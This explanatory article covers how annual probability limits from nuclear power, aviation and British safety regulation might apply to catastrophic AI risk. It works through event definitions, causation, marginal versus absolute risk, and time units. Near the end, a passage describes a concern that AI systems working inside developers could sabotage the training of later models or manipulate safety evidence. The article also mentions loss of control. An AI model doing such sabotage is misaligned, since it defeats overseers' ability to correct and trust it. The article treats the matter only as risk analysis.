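# Annual probability thresholds for catastrophic AI incidents, and whether they stay valid as models change

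## What is an annual probability threshold, and how do other industries use one?

An annual probability threshold is a limit on how likely a specified catastrophe may be in any one year. If the estimated probability exceeds the limit, the operator must stop the activity or make it safer. Regulators of nuclear power, aviation and hazardous industry have used such limits for decades. The limits are usually very low, such as one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation, or one catastrophic failure of a given type per billion flight hours. Researchers and policymakers now discuss whether such thresholds could govern advanced AI, where the feared events include biological attacks planned with an AI model's help, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and the loss of human control over AI systems. Thresholds are harder to apply to AI because there is little record of past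 catastrophes to count, and because developers retrain, replace and redeploy their models within months, while a reactor or an airliner stays much the same for decades.

### Probability, rate and belief

Safety engineers define risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide on safety in standards. The paper distinguishes it from a broader definition of risk as any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including gains. Under the safety definition, a risk threshold is a limit on how likely a harm of a stated severity may be. A probability such as one in 10,000 a year becomes a threshold only when someone specifies the harm, which could be one death, a thousand deaths, a billion dollars of damage,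 or an event such as a terrorist group acquiring a biological weapon.

The time unit needs equal care. The annual probability of an event is the chance that it happens at least once within a year. Behind it lies the hazard rate, written λ, which is the expected number of events per unit of time at a given moment. Suppose that λ is constant and that events occur independently of one another. Cut a period of length T into n short slices. The chance of an event in one slice is about λT/n, so the chance of getting through all n slices unharmed is (1 − λT/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−λT) as the slices shrink. The probability of at least one event in the period is the remainder:

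P(T) = 1 − exp(−λT)

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% over ten years. Setting 1 − exp(−10λ) equal to 0.10 gives λ = −ln(0.9)/10, or about 0.01054 a year. With that rate and T = 1, the formula gives an annual probability of about 1.05%. Dividing 10% by ten gives 1%, which is close enough here, but the error grows as the probability rises. A 50% chance over ten years is about 6.7% a year, while dividing by ten gives 5%.

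The conversion holds only if the rate is constant. When λ changes over time, the area under the curve of λ replaces λT, and very different histories can have the same area. A 10% chance over a decade could mean a steady 1.05% a year, or nine years of almost no risk and a single year at nearly 10%.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets its safety goals as annual averages, but its staff observed that risk can be substantially higher for short periods, for example while operators of a pressurised-water reactor have partly drained its cooling system during a shutdown (NRC, 1998). Suppose a reactor has a hazard rate of 5×10⁻⁵ a year for fifty weeks and 10⁻³ a year for the other two. Its average is about 9×10⁻⁵, which is within a limit of 10⁻⁴, even though the rate was ten times the limit for two weeks.

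Finally, a probability can be a frequency or a credence. A frequency is calculated from counts, such as accidents divided by flight-hours. A credence expresses a degree of belief, and a person can hold one about an event that has never happened. If 400 reactors each had one chance in 10,000 a year of core damage, there would be about one such accident every 25 years, and an estimate that was wrong by a factor of ten would be noticed within a working lifetime. A credence about an unprecedented catastrophe can't be checked against a record of accidents in this way. Many of the official numbers below fall between the two, because engineers measure how often pumps and valves fail, then calculate the frequency of an accident that few of them will ever observe.

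### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

AI policy uses the word "threshold" for three different quantities. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, separate them by what each one measures. ("Frontier AI" is the usual name for the most capable general-purpose systems.)

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act, for instance, classes a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as posing systemic risk. Developers can easily measure compute and forecast it before training starts, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter, to pick out models to examine more closely.

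A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which extra safeguards become necessary, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen. Testers can check a model for these abilities, which are more closely related to harm than computation is. But they are still an indirect measure, because harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are, whether they can access it and how well society has prepared.

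A risk threshold sets a limit on the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. Risk is what people ultimately care about, and it is the hardest of the three quantities to estimate. The labels are easy to confuse. For example, OpenAI's 2023 safety framework used "risk thresholds" for levels that it defined by model capabilities.

Koessler and colleagues recommend combining the last two. A company or regulator would first set the acceptable risk, then build a risk model, which describes how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm. It would use the risk model to estimate the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit without safeguards. That level would become the capability threshold, the basis for day-to-day decisions. They also allow comparing estimated risk directly with the limit, as other industries normally do, but only as one consideration among several while the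 estimates remain unreliable. They also favor setting the acceptable level in advance because a company that has already built a model has an incentive to find its risk acceptable. With the limit fixed, the company may underestimate the risk instead.

### Aviation: one in a billion flight-hours

The best-known number in safety regulation is 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour, the limit for a catastrophic failure condition in a large aircraft. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft caused by one or more faults, such as the loss of all flight controls. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance on showing that aircraft systems are safe enough, gives the number's history in an appendix.

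British regulators worked it out in the 1960s and afterwards for Concorde, the supersonic airliner. They began with experience: a severe accident occurred about once in a million flight-hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour. They estimated roughly that the design of aircraft systems caused 10% of such accidents, which left a budget of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. Checking that every hazard on the aircraft added up to less than this total proved onerous. So they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

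10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour

Only the first of the three inputs came from an accident record. The second was a rough estimate, and the regulators chose the third, the number of failure conditions, for convenience. If they had assumed a thousand failure conditions, the threshold would be 10⁻¹⁰.

The FAA took over the approach in 1982 and has kept the values. Less severe conditions may be more frequent, in steps of a hundred:

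| Severity of the failure condition | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight-hour (order of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the flight crew | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

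A manufacturer calculates a rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per flight hour from the failure rates of parts. It cannot observe the rate directly, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight. In one of the FAA's worked examples, an active fault has a probability of 2.5×10⁻⁷ during a flight of two and a half hours. A second, hidden fault can persist until the next inspection and has a probability of 4×10⁻³. The two faults together would be catastrophic. If they are independent, the probability of both is the product, 10⁻⁹. The design still fails, because the FAA separately caps the probability of such a hidden fault at 10⁻³.

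The FAA does not allow any single fault to lead to catastrophe, however low its calculated probability. Meeting 10⁻⁹ is also not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The FAA states that the values are not goals for the accident rate. Treating them as goals would allow too many accidents. If 1,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year and all hundred conditions were exactly at the limit, the fleet would lose an aircraft to system failures about once every three years. To do better than that, the agency relies on fail-safe design, in which backups and warnings contain the effects of a fault.

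The same agency also licenses rocket launches, but there it has moved from separate limits to a total. According to Koessler and colleagues, it used to apply a limit of 30×10⁻⁶ to each of three dangers (debris, toxic release and blast), then replaced these with a combined limit of 10⁻⁴, which is close to their sum. When an activity has several routes to disaster, the limit for each one has to be lower than the limit for the whole activity to keep the total tolerated risk the same.

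### US nuclear power: a thousandth of everyday risk

For a long time, American nuclear regulators set no explicit numerical limits on risk. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of the public but does not define it. Regulators considered hypothetical severe accidents and required conservative designs to protect against them, but never calculated the remaining risk. The government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study introduced the first method for calculating that risk in American reactors. The method, probabilistic risk assessment, breaks an accident into steps and combines their probabilities. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to spell out its safety philosophy. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in August 2025,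 describes what followed.

The NRC adopted its goals in 1986, after a trial version in 1983. Under these goals, nuclear plants should add no significant risk to the life and health of individuals, and their risk to society should be no greater than, or comparable to, that of competing ways of generating electricity. The NRC made the goals concrete with two numerical objectives. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents that Americans generally face. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

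More recent industry guidance, which the NRC has endorsed with clarifications, converts these percentages to 5×10⁻⁷ and 2×10⁻⁶ per plant-year. These figures are a thousandth of the background risks, which are about one in 2,000 a year for dying in an accident and one in 500 for dying of cancer.

Neither objective is easy to apply to a particular reactor, because each depends on weather, evacuation and where people live. Engineers therefore estimate how often certain events will happen inside the plant. The most familiar measure is core damage frequency, the estimated number of core-damaging accidents per reactor-year, which has a benchmark of 10⁻⁴. A second benchmark, from 1997, is 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year for a large early release, meaning a large escape of radioactivity before people nearby can leave.

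If core damage occurs at 10⁻⁴ a year and the containment building fails in one case out of ten, large releases occur at 10⁻⁵ a year. The objective of 5×10⁻⁷ a year for prompt death is then met if a large release has at most a 5% chance of killing the average person within a mile.

The core damage figure has less legal force than its fame suggests. The NRC included it as a design objective in the 1983 trial version of its policy but left it out of the final policy in 1986. In 1990 the Commission brought it back as "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging regulations, but directed staff not to impose such subsidiary objectives as requirements because the uncertainties in the calculations were so large. This history contradicts *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan's comparison of four industries for the think tank International Center for Future Generations, which presents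 the figure as a level that American operators must demonstrate.

When the industry set itself a stricter target of 10⁻⁵ for new designs, the Commission welcomed it but declined to make it a requirement either. Plants comply with the law by following detailed rules, and the goals are used mainly to judge whether those rules are good enough. Koessler and colleagues propose a similar indirect role for thresholds in AI.

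The goals cover only death and illness. They set no objective for contaminated land or economic loss, although NRC staff cited Chernobyl as evidence that these can be major harms. The 1983 version also excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material, on the ground that there was no basis for measuring the risk. The same exclusion for AI would leave out many of the feared catastrophes, because they begin with deliberate misuse.

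### Britain: two limits with a duty between them

British regulators use two limits on an individual's yearly risk of death. Koessler and colleagues report that in the nuclear industry, a risk to a member of the public above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 10⁻⁶ is "broadly acceptable". Between the two, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

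In practice, most of the argument is about risks in this middle band. The operator writes a safety case, which sets out the hazards and explains why reducing the risk further would cost too much, and the regulator judges each plant separately. Behrens and Özcan conclude that this makes fixed numbers matter less in Britain than in the United States. Critics of ALARP find it vague and say it can cause harmful risk aversion and stifle innovation. Its defenders answer that a single threshold gives operators no reason to reduce risk further once they meet it.

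Limits on individual risk do not account for the number of people a single catastrophe could kill. If a plant's only possible accident would kill all one million inhabitants of a city, and had a probability of one in a million a year, each inhabitant would face an annual risk of 10⁻⁶, which is at the edge of the broadly acceptable region. The NRC's advisory committee remarked in 1985 that the American cancer objective is also a limit on individual risk, since the number of people affected does not enter into it.

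Regulators therefore add limits on societal risk, the risk that one event kills many people. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, set out a widely used criterion in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. By the formula for a constant rate, an installation that runs exactly at this limit for 40 years has about a 0.8% chance of such an accident over that period.

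### Curves of frequency against number of deaths

A criterion for 50 deaths doesn't specify what frequency to allow for 5 or 5,000 deaths. An F-N curve covers the whole range. The horizontal axis is a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis is F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. Both axes are logarithmic. F is cumulative, so the curve never rises from left to right. The regulator draws a limit line on the same axes, and an installation passes if its curve lies below that line everywhere.

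The simplest limit is a straight line on which F falls tenfold whenever N rises tenfold. Drawn through the British point of 50 deaths and one in 5,000 a year, it has the equation F = 0.01/N. Consider an imaginary plant with three possible accidents:

| Deaths in the accident | Frequency of this accident per year | F: frequency of accidents at least this deadly | Limit, 0.01/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁻³ | 1.11×10⁻³ | 5×10⁻³ |
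| 20 | 10⁻⁴ | 1.1×10⁻⁴ | 5×10⁻⁴ |
| 5,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 2×10⁻⁶ |

The plant meets the threshold for small and medium accidents, but its largest accident is five times too likely. Its owner could make that accident five times rarer, or limit it to 1,000 deaths, for example by building farther from a town.

The slope of the line reflects a moral judgement. On a line like this one, accidents that kill between 10 and 100 people may cause as many deaths per year on average as accidents that kill between 1,000 and 10,000. Anyone who thinks a thousand deaths at once are worse than a thousand separate deaths will want a steeper line. The NRC's advisory committee took that view in its 1980 trial proposal, which gave early deaths a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.2. If the number of deaths is raised to that power, an accident with 1,000 early deaths counts as nearly 4,000.

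In 1967, before either regime adopted its present numbers, F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority proposed a criterion for reactors that tied the frequency of an accident to its consequence. He measured the consequence by the amount of radioactive iodine released.

### How regulators choose the level

These limits are calculated exactly, but from much less exact starting points. Koessler and colleagues reviewed thresholds in several industries and found three main ways of choosing a level. Some regulators look at risks that people already accept, such as driving, and some look at the risks of a competing technology, as the NRC did with coal. Few use the third method, a systematic analysis of costs and benefits. Koessler and colleagues name shipping as the exception, but its regulators took a key figure from aviation, the ratio of benefit to deaths, with company revenue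 as the measure of benefit. For AI, revenue would miss benefits such as basic scientific advances.

Most regulators appear to copy a number from another industry or country, which probably explains why so many of them have settled on 10⁻⁶ a year for the individual risk of death. They have not agreed on a limit for large accidents. In a survey by Ehrhart and colleagues (2020) that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 10⁻⁶ a year for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain to 10⁻¹¹ a year for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. Part of this gap may exist because a national transport system contains far more activity than one tunnel. But that difference alone can hardly explain a factor of 100,000, so AI regulators have no established figure for mass-casualty accidents that they could simply adopt.

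### What the regimes have in common

Each of these limits applies to a system with defined boundaries. The NRC's limits cover one plant and the people living within one or ten miles of it. The FAA's covers one type of aircraft, built to an approved design and flown and maintained by approved procedures. Ziosi and colleagues say the first step of any risk management process is to define the system's boundaries, its intended use and the criteria for acceptable risk, before estimating anything. This step is already difficult for a general-purpose AI model, because what the model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools and other systems they connect it to.

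Each regime also has an identifiable operator or manufacturer that must make the case for safety, and a public authority that can reject that case. In the four industries that Behrens and Özcan compared (nuclear power, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals), government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, the company must show that it meets that level, and inspectors check repeatedly. Nuclear operators need a licence to build, run or dismantle a plant, and the regulator can withdraw it. A threshold that an operator chose for itself and that no outsider could verify would work differently, even if the number were the same.

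The last common element is operating experience, which took time to build up. In 1956 American regulators could not have calculated the probability of a reactor accident, because power reactors had run too little and the methods did not exist. By 1995, after the NRC had asked every licensee to search its plant for weaknesses, most operating plants had a probabilistic risk assessment, though the quality varied. In aviation, British regulators derived their limit from the existing accident rate. The FAA says it has left the Concorde values unchanged because aircraft designed with them and the accompanying fail-safe rules have continued to be acceptably safe in service.

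## What must be specified before a threshold for AI has a definite meaning?

Suppose a regulator requires that the probability of an AI catastrophe not exceed 10⁻⁴, or one in 10,000, in any year. Two assessors could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it meets this limit. They might differ on whether to count only attacks that kill thousands of people or smaller ones too, and on whether to attribute to the model the whole risk of such an attack or only the part it adds. Nuclear and aviation regulators settled most questions of this kind when they defined core damage and catastrophic failure conditions. These questions are still open for AI, and the answer to any of them can change whether a model meets the limit.

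### Which event counts

Suppose that attackers using a certain model kill at least ten people with a frequency of 10⁻³ a year, at least 1,000 with a frequency of 5×10⁻⁵, and at least a million with a frequency of 10⁻⁶. If the limit is 10⁻⁴ catastrophes a year, the model is at ten times the limit when a catastrophe means at least ten deaths, half the limit when it means at least 1,000, and a hundredth of the limit when it means at least a million.

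Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI developer's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, reserves that term for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. For novel biological and chemical weapons, the term refers to consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Some laws have their own numerical definitions, and Anthropic addresses these in separate documents.

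The definition must also specify what counts as a single event. A limit on events with at least 1,000 deaths doesn't cover a thousand ransomware attacks on hospitals that each kill two patients, unless the assessor treats the whole campaign as one event. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends thresholds that cover small harms that compound as well as single catastrophes, and that count damage to property, human rights and the environment alongside deaths.

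*CENTRY* (2026), a proposed framework for estimating and regulating AI risk, avoids the problem of counting events. It defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period, so an assessor multiplies the harm of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. On this measure, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths counts the same as 100 certain deaths. The measure therefore gives very large losses no extra weight, unlike a steep limit line on an F-N curve.

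### What counts as AI having caused it

Lawyers often use a "but-for" test, under which an action caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) quotes a strict version from Meta's safety framework, in which a model reaches the critical threshold only if a given catastrophe scenario would not occur without that particular model.

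Suppose the annual probability of a mass-casualty biological attack is 2×10⁻⁴ without AI and 2.6×10⁻⁴ with it, and that attackers consult an AI model in four out of five cases. If the limit covers every attack in which AI played some part, the relevant probability is about 2.1×10⁻⁴, which is above the limit. If it covers only attacks that would not have happened without AI, the probability is 6×10⁻⁵, which is within the limit.

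The but-for test fails when several models could do the same job. If an attacker could use either of two equally capable models, removing one changes nothing, because the attacker would use the other. Neither model is then a but-for cause of any attack, although together they add 6×10⁻⁵ a year.

Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who has spent a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mine's operator can argue that its own failure to protect the worker made no difference. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five operators liable anyway. A threshold for AI could follow the same rule and count against a model every harm to which it materially contributed. The same attack would then count against several models, so the models' figures would not add up to the total risk.

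### Whose risk the limit covers

If 10⁻⁴ a year is the limit for the whole industry, someone has to divide it. With five developers that each run four models, an equal share is

10⁻⁴ ÷ (5 × 4) = 5×10⁻⁶ per model-year

and each developer's share is 2×10⁻⁵. A model with a risk of 10⁻⁵ a year is at a tenth of the industry's limit and half of its developer's, but at twice its own.

British regulators divided their risk budget for Concorde among a hundred failure conditions in the same way, but the number of AI models is less stable. If a sixth developer enters with four models, each model's share falls to about 4.2×10⁻⁶, and a model that passed at 4.5×10⁻⁶ now fails although it has not changed. If the regulator keeps the share the same, the industry's total rises to 1.2×10⁻⁴. The equal split also gives a model with a thousand users the same allowance as one with a hundred million, and it reserves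 nothing for stolen models or for those that anyone can download.

The division also assumes that the risks add. For harms that one model causes by itself, this is cautious, because the chance of at least one event never exceeds the sum of the separate chances, whether or not the risks are correlated. Twenty independent risks of 5×10⁻⁶ give a combined risk of 9.9995×10⁻⁵, slightly below their sum of 10⁻⁴. But if the models are perfect substitutes and the same attackers would succeed with any of them, the combined risk could be as low as 5×10⁻⁶, and the limit would be twenty times stricter than the regulator intended.

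Adding probabilities also overstates the total when they are large. In a comment on the blog post *marginal risk is bs*, a reader imagines developers who each have an 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone. The first such AI built has a 90% chance of being unsafe. The chance of disaster is 86.4% with two developers and 89.28% with three, so the third adds less than three percentage points. If each developer's chance were 0.1% instead of 80%, the third would add almost as much as the first.

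The assumption understates risk when models are more dangerous together than apart. Williams and colleagues cite research showing that people can combine models with different strengths to do harm that no single model would enable. Twenty models form 190 pairs. If each pair created an extra risk of 10⁻⁶ a year, the pairs alone would contribute 1.9×10⁻⁴, nearly twice the industry's allowance, even if every model passed its own test.

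A fixed limit per model also rewards a developer for splitting one product into four models, since each gets its own limit. A limit per developer removes this incentive. Anthropic's periodic risk reports come close to that scope, as they cover all of its publicly deployed models and some that it uses only internally. But it is not always clear which developer a model's risk should count against. Ziosi and colleagues observe that customers who retrain a model for their own purposes blur the line between user and producer, and that there is no standard way to list which systems depend on which. *CENTRY* goes further and says that risk is not a property of a model in isolation, because it changes with the data, computing resources and deployment conditions. It proposes a risk budget for each component of a system.

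A limit on worldwide risk would have to include developers in every country. A national regulator can enforce only the part that applies to companies in its jurisdiction, and it must either subtract other developers' risk from the total or ignore that risk.

### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total risk from an activity, while marginal risk is how much one model or developer changes that risk relative to a baseline. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer a limit on marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. Where AI creates a new danger, such as a system that escapes human control, there is no earlier risk to subtract. Koessler and colleagues would state a marginal increase as an absolute number rather than a percentage, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

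The result then depends on the baseline. Williams and colleagues list four possibilities: human performance, the world at an earlier date such as 2023, the developer's own previous model, and a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reduces the choice to a pre-AI baseline, which leaves out modern AI systems, and a post-AI baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. Its review of developers' safety policies found that they do not consistently specify which baseline they use.

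With a post-AI baseline, total risk can keep growing even if every developer reports accurately and stays within the limit. Suppose a developer may release any model that adds no more than 10⁻⁵ a year to the risk from existing models. Five developers each release four models a year, and each model adds 5×10⁻⁶, half the limit. The industry has added 10⁻⁴ to the annual risk after one year and 2×10⁻⁴ after two. A regulator who measured from a fixed 2023 baseline and allowed a total increase of 10⁻⁴ would stop the twenty-first model.

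*marginal risk is bs* adds that a developer can stay within such a limit, however large the total increase, by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. A cap on the speed of the increase would prevent this, but the author had not seen anyone propose one. Even then, ten developers would raise the total ten times as fast as one.

Some increases are also permanent. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall an open-weight model, because anyone can download and keep its trained parameters. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* therefore rejects judging a new open-weight model by how much it adds to the last one, calling this a slippery slope.

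A competitor's model is an especially permissive baseline, because the least careful company sets it. If a rival releases a similar model with weak safeguards, a developer may argue that its own safeguards no longer make the world safer. Williams and colleagues doubt that this is often true. For deliberate misuse, the argument holds only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. The risk of accidents, such as harmful medical advice, grows with the number of people exposed. If one model has a 1% chance of causing a loss of control, a second such model could double that chance.

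Marginal risk is still worth using, partly because it is easier to measure. Testers can compare novices who have a model with novices who have only a search engine, even if nobody knows how often such people attempt an attack. Converting the difference into an annual probability still requires that missing number. Marginal risk also measures how much a decision changes the risk, which a company needs to know when deciding whether to release a model.

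Anthropic also argues that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued without strong ones. The least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This collective-action argument depends on the others continuing regardless. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis in terms of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but a risk that one company can't avoid may be avoidable for a government that regulates all of them. Koessler and colleagues also warn that if developers count the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

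*marginal risk is bs* objects that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so a naive estimate of one developer's share is at least a tenth of the total risk. Dividing an unacceptable risk of extinction by ten would hardly make it acceptable. After a comment about three developers, the author conceded that the marginal share can be much smaller when any one of several projects would be enough to cause the disaster. But the total risk in the three-developer example was close to 90%, so a small marginal risk was not reassuring.

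Marginal comparisons do not have to let risk grow. The GAMAB principle in European transport regulation, named from the French for "globally at least as good", requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. An AI threshold that permits a small addition at each release is much looser. A developer could still use marginal risk for its own decisions if someone also tracked the total from a fixed baseline. Anthropic has committed to acknowledging when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if its own contribution to the total is small. This makes the total more visible but does not limit it.

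### Which estimate to compare with the limit

An assessor rarely ends up with a single probability. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), for instance, uses simulation to combine experts' uncertain judgements into a distribution over the overall risk. Someone must then decide which point on that distribution to compare with the limit. Suppose the limit is 10⁻⁴ a year, and nine out of ten equally credible experts put the risk at 10⁻⁵ a year while the tenth puts it at 2×10⁻³. The median is a tenth of the limit, the mean is about twice the limit, and an upper bound that covers all ten experts' estimates is twenty times the limit.

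A threshold must specify whether it applies to the median risk estimate or to an upper bound. A developer that knows little about its model will fail an upper-bound test until it learns more, but it may pass a median test however widely the estimates differ. For the extra ability that a model gives its users, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests comparing either the mean or the upper end of a confidence interval with the threshold, and running a larger test if the interval overlaps the threshold. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts and found general agreement that thresholds should account for uncertainty, but no consensus on how to justify a specific one.

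The allocation of 5×10⁻⁶ per model works only if every assessor uses means. The means of twenty risks add up to the mean of their sum, but medians and upper bounds do not generally add this way. Twenty models could each have a median risk of 5×10⁻⁶ and still have a combined mean risk far above 10⁻⁴.

Assessors must also agree on whether to count safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish inherent risk, before any safeguards, from residual risk, which remains after them. If the inherent risk is 10⁻³ a year, safeguards that remove 95% of it lower the risk to 5×10⁻⁵, while safeguards that remove 80% leave it at 2×10⁻⁴, over the limit. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* argued for ignoring safeguards when applying some thresholds, because at the time users could trivially bypass nearly all of them or remove them by retraining the model.

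### Is a year the right unit?

Limits per flight-hour or per reactor-year apply to each unit of exposure, so they allow total risk to grow with the industry. The equivalent unit for AI might be a query, or an hour of work by an AI agent. At a risk of 10⁻¹⁵ per query, 100 billion queries a year produce an annual risk of 10⁻⁴. If use triples and the risk per query stays the same, the annual risk triples. A limit per calendar year would force developers to make each query safer as use grows.

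A calendar year is a natural unit for risk that builds up over time, but not all risk does. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition, and it accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. For example, an asteroid impact by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029. A transition risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a step risk, comes from moving into a new condition, and it does not generally depend on how long the move takes. According to *State vs. step risk*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bostrom appears to have originated the distinction in his book *Superintelligence*. Toby Ord also discusses it in *The Precipice* (2020).

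Let q be the transition risk and λ a constant hazard rate during the T years that the transition takes. If the two are independent, the total probability of catastrophe is

1 − (1 − q) × exp(−λT)

Suppose the change from today's AI to systems far more capable than people has a transition risk of 2%, however long it takes, and other dangers add 0.1% a year until it is complete. If the change takes two years, the total risk is about 2.2%, an average of 1.1% a year. If it takes ten years, the total is about 3.0%, an average of only 0.3% a year. An annual limit of 0.5% would forbid the faster route and permit the slower one, even though the slower one is more dangerous overall.

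That result depends on q staying the same. If researchers used the extra eight years to halve the transition risk, the slower route would be safer, with a total risk of about 2.0%. A transition risk alone therefore creates no presumption for or against delay, according to the EA Forum page.

The same page calls AI perhaps the clearest example of a transition risk among the threats to humanity's survival. But AI also creates state risks. Criminals can misuse a public model for as long as it remains available, so the total risk of misuse grows with every month. The risk that a new kind of system escapes control when its developers first run it is closer to a transition risk.

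### Harm that begins now and happens later

A twelve-month window can miss a biological weapon that takes longer to develop, as Koessler and colleagues point out. Suppose a developer offers a model during 2027 and then retires it. Attackers who learned from it have a 10⁻⁵ chance of causing a catastrophe in 2027, a 4×10⁻⁵ chance in 2028 and a 7×10⁻⁵ chance in 2029. No single year exceeds an annual threshold of 10⁻⁴, but the year of service creates a total risk of about 1.2×10⁻⁴, most of it after the model is retired.

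An assessor can avoid this by assigning all future harm to the year its cause occurred. Radiation protection uses a similar convention, the committed dose, which assigns future exposure from inhaled or swallowed material to the year of intake. But the assessor must then forecast several years of attacks instead of one.

Sabotage by an AI system is a harder case, because the first event may injure nobody. Anthropic is concerned about systems that work inside AI companies and could manipulate how developers train later models, or the evidence about whether those models are safe. The result could be "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Suppose that the chance of such sabotage this year is 1%, and that it would raise the probability of a later catastrophe by five percentage points. The risk of sabotage this year then adds 5×10⁻⁴ to the probability of a later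 catastrophe, which is five times the limit. An assessor who counts only this year's deaths would record nothing. A regulator could instead set a separate limit for the sabotage itself, and would then not need to estimate how much it raises the probability of a later catastrophe.

### Events after which no later year exists

The nuclear industry can survive a core-damaging accident, and regulators can count it and learn from it, as American regulators did after Three Mile Island. Human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI could happen only once, and nobody could tighten the rules afterwards.

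For such events, a constant annual limit controls only how fast the total risk grows. If the risk is 10⁻⁴ a year, the cumulative probability is about 1% over a century and 63% over 10,000 years. To keep the total bounded, the limit has to fall over time. If it started at 10⁻⁴ a year and halved every ten years, the risk over the whole future would be about 0.2%.

### Limits per year, per run, per decision and per transition

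A regulator could attach the limit to something other than a year:

| The limit applies to | Risk it controls well | How the total can still grow |
|---|---|---|
| One year | Misuse and other risk that accrues while models are in use | The years add up, and a slow transition may carry more risk than a fast one |
| One training run | Escape or sabotage during training | Developers train more models, and harm from later use falls outside the limit |
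| One deployment decision | The lasting consequences of a release | Developers release more models, and internal use before release falls outside the limit |
| The whole transition | The total risk of reaching a new level of AI | The transition may have no clear end, so dangerous activity continues outside the limit |

If each training run carries a risk of 5×10⁻⁶, twenty runs a year reach an annual limit of 10⁻⁴, and forty runs reach twice that limit. A limit per deployment decision fits open-weight models better than an annual one, because the developer decides once and can't reverse the release. If such a model adds a risk of 10⁻⁵ a year for twenty years, the decision to release it carries a total risk of about 2×10⁻⁴.

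A cap of 10⁻³ on the whole transition would allow ten years at 10⁻⁴, or a single year at 10⁻³. A regulator who objects to concentrating the risk in one year could also set an annual limit. The timing of checks is separate from the period a limit covers. A developer could test its compliance with an annual limit before training, before deployment and whenever it releases a new version, which are among the times Schuett and colleagues asked their experts about. A cap on the whole transition would also require someone to track the combined risk from all developers, since no developer can tell by itself how much of the allowance its competitors have used.

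## What numbers have been proposed for AI, and on what grounds?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, takes his number from nuclear power. He said in New Delhi in February 2026 that European nuclear plants must keep their risk of failure below one in ten million a year (Mint, 2026). He also said that some AI companies publicly put the risk of human extinction from their technology at 10–20%, and that engineers at leading laboratories have told him 60–70%. He concluded that "we're off by a factor of 10 to 50 million".

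His own figures give a smaller factor. A 10% risk is one million times the limit of one in ten million, and a 70% risk is seven million times it. Even if extinction were certain, the factor would be only ten million.

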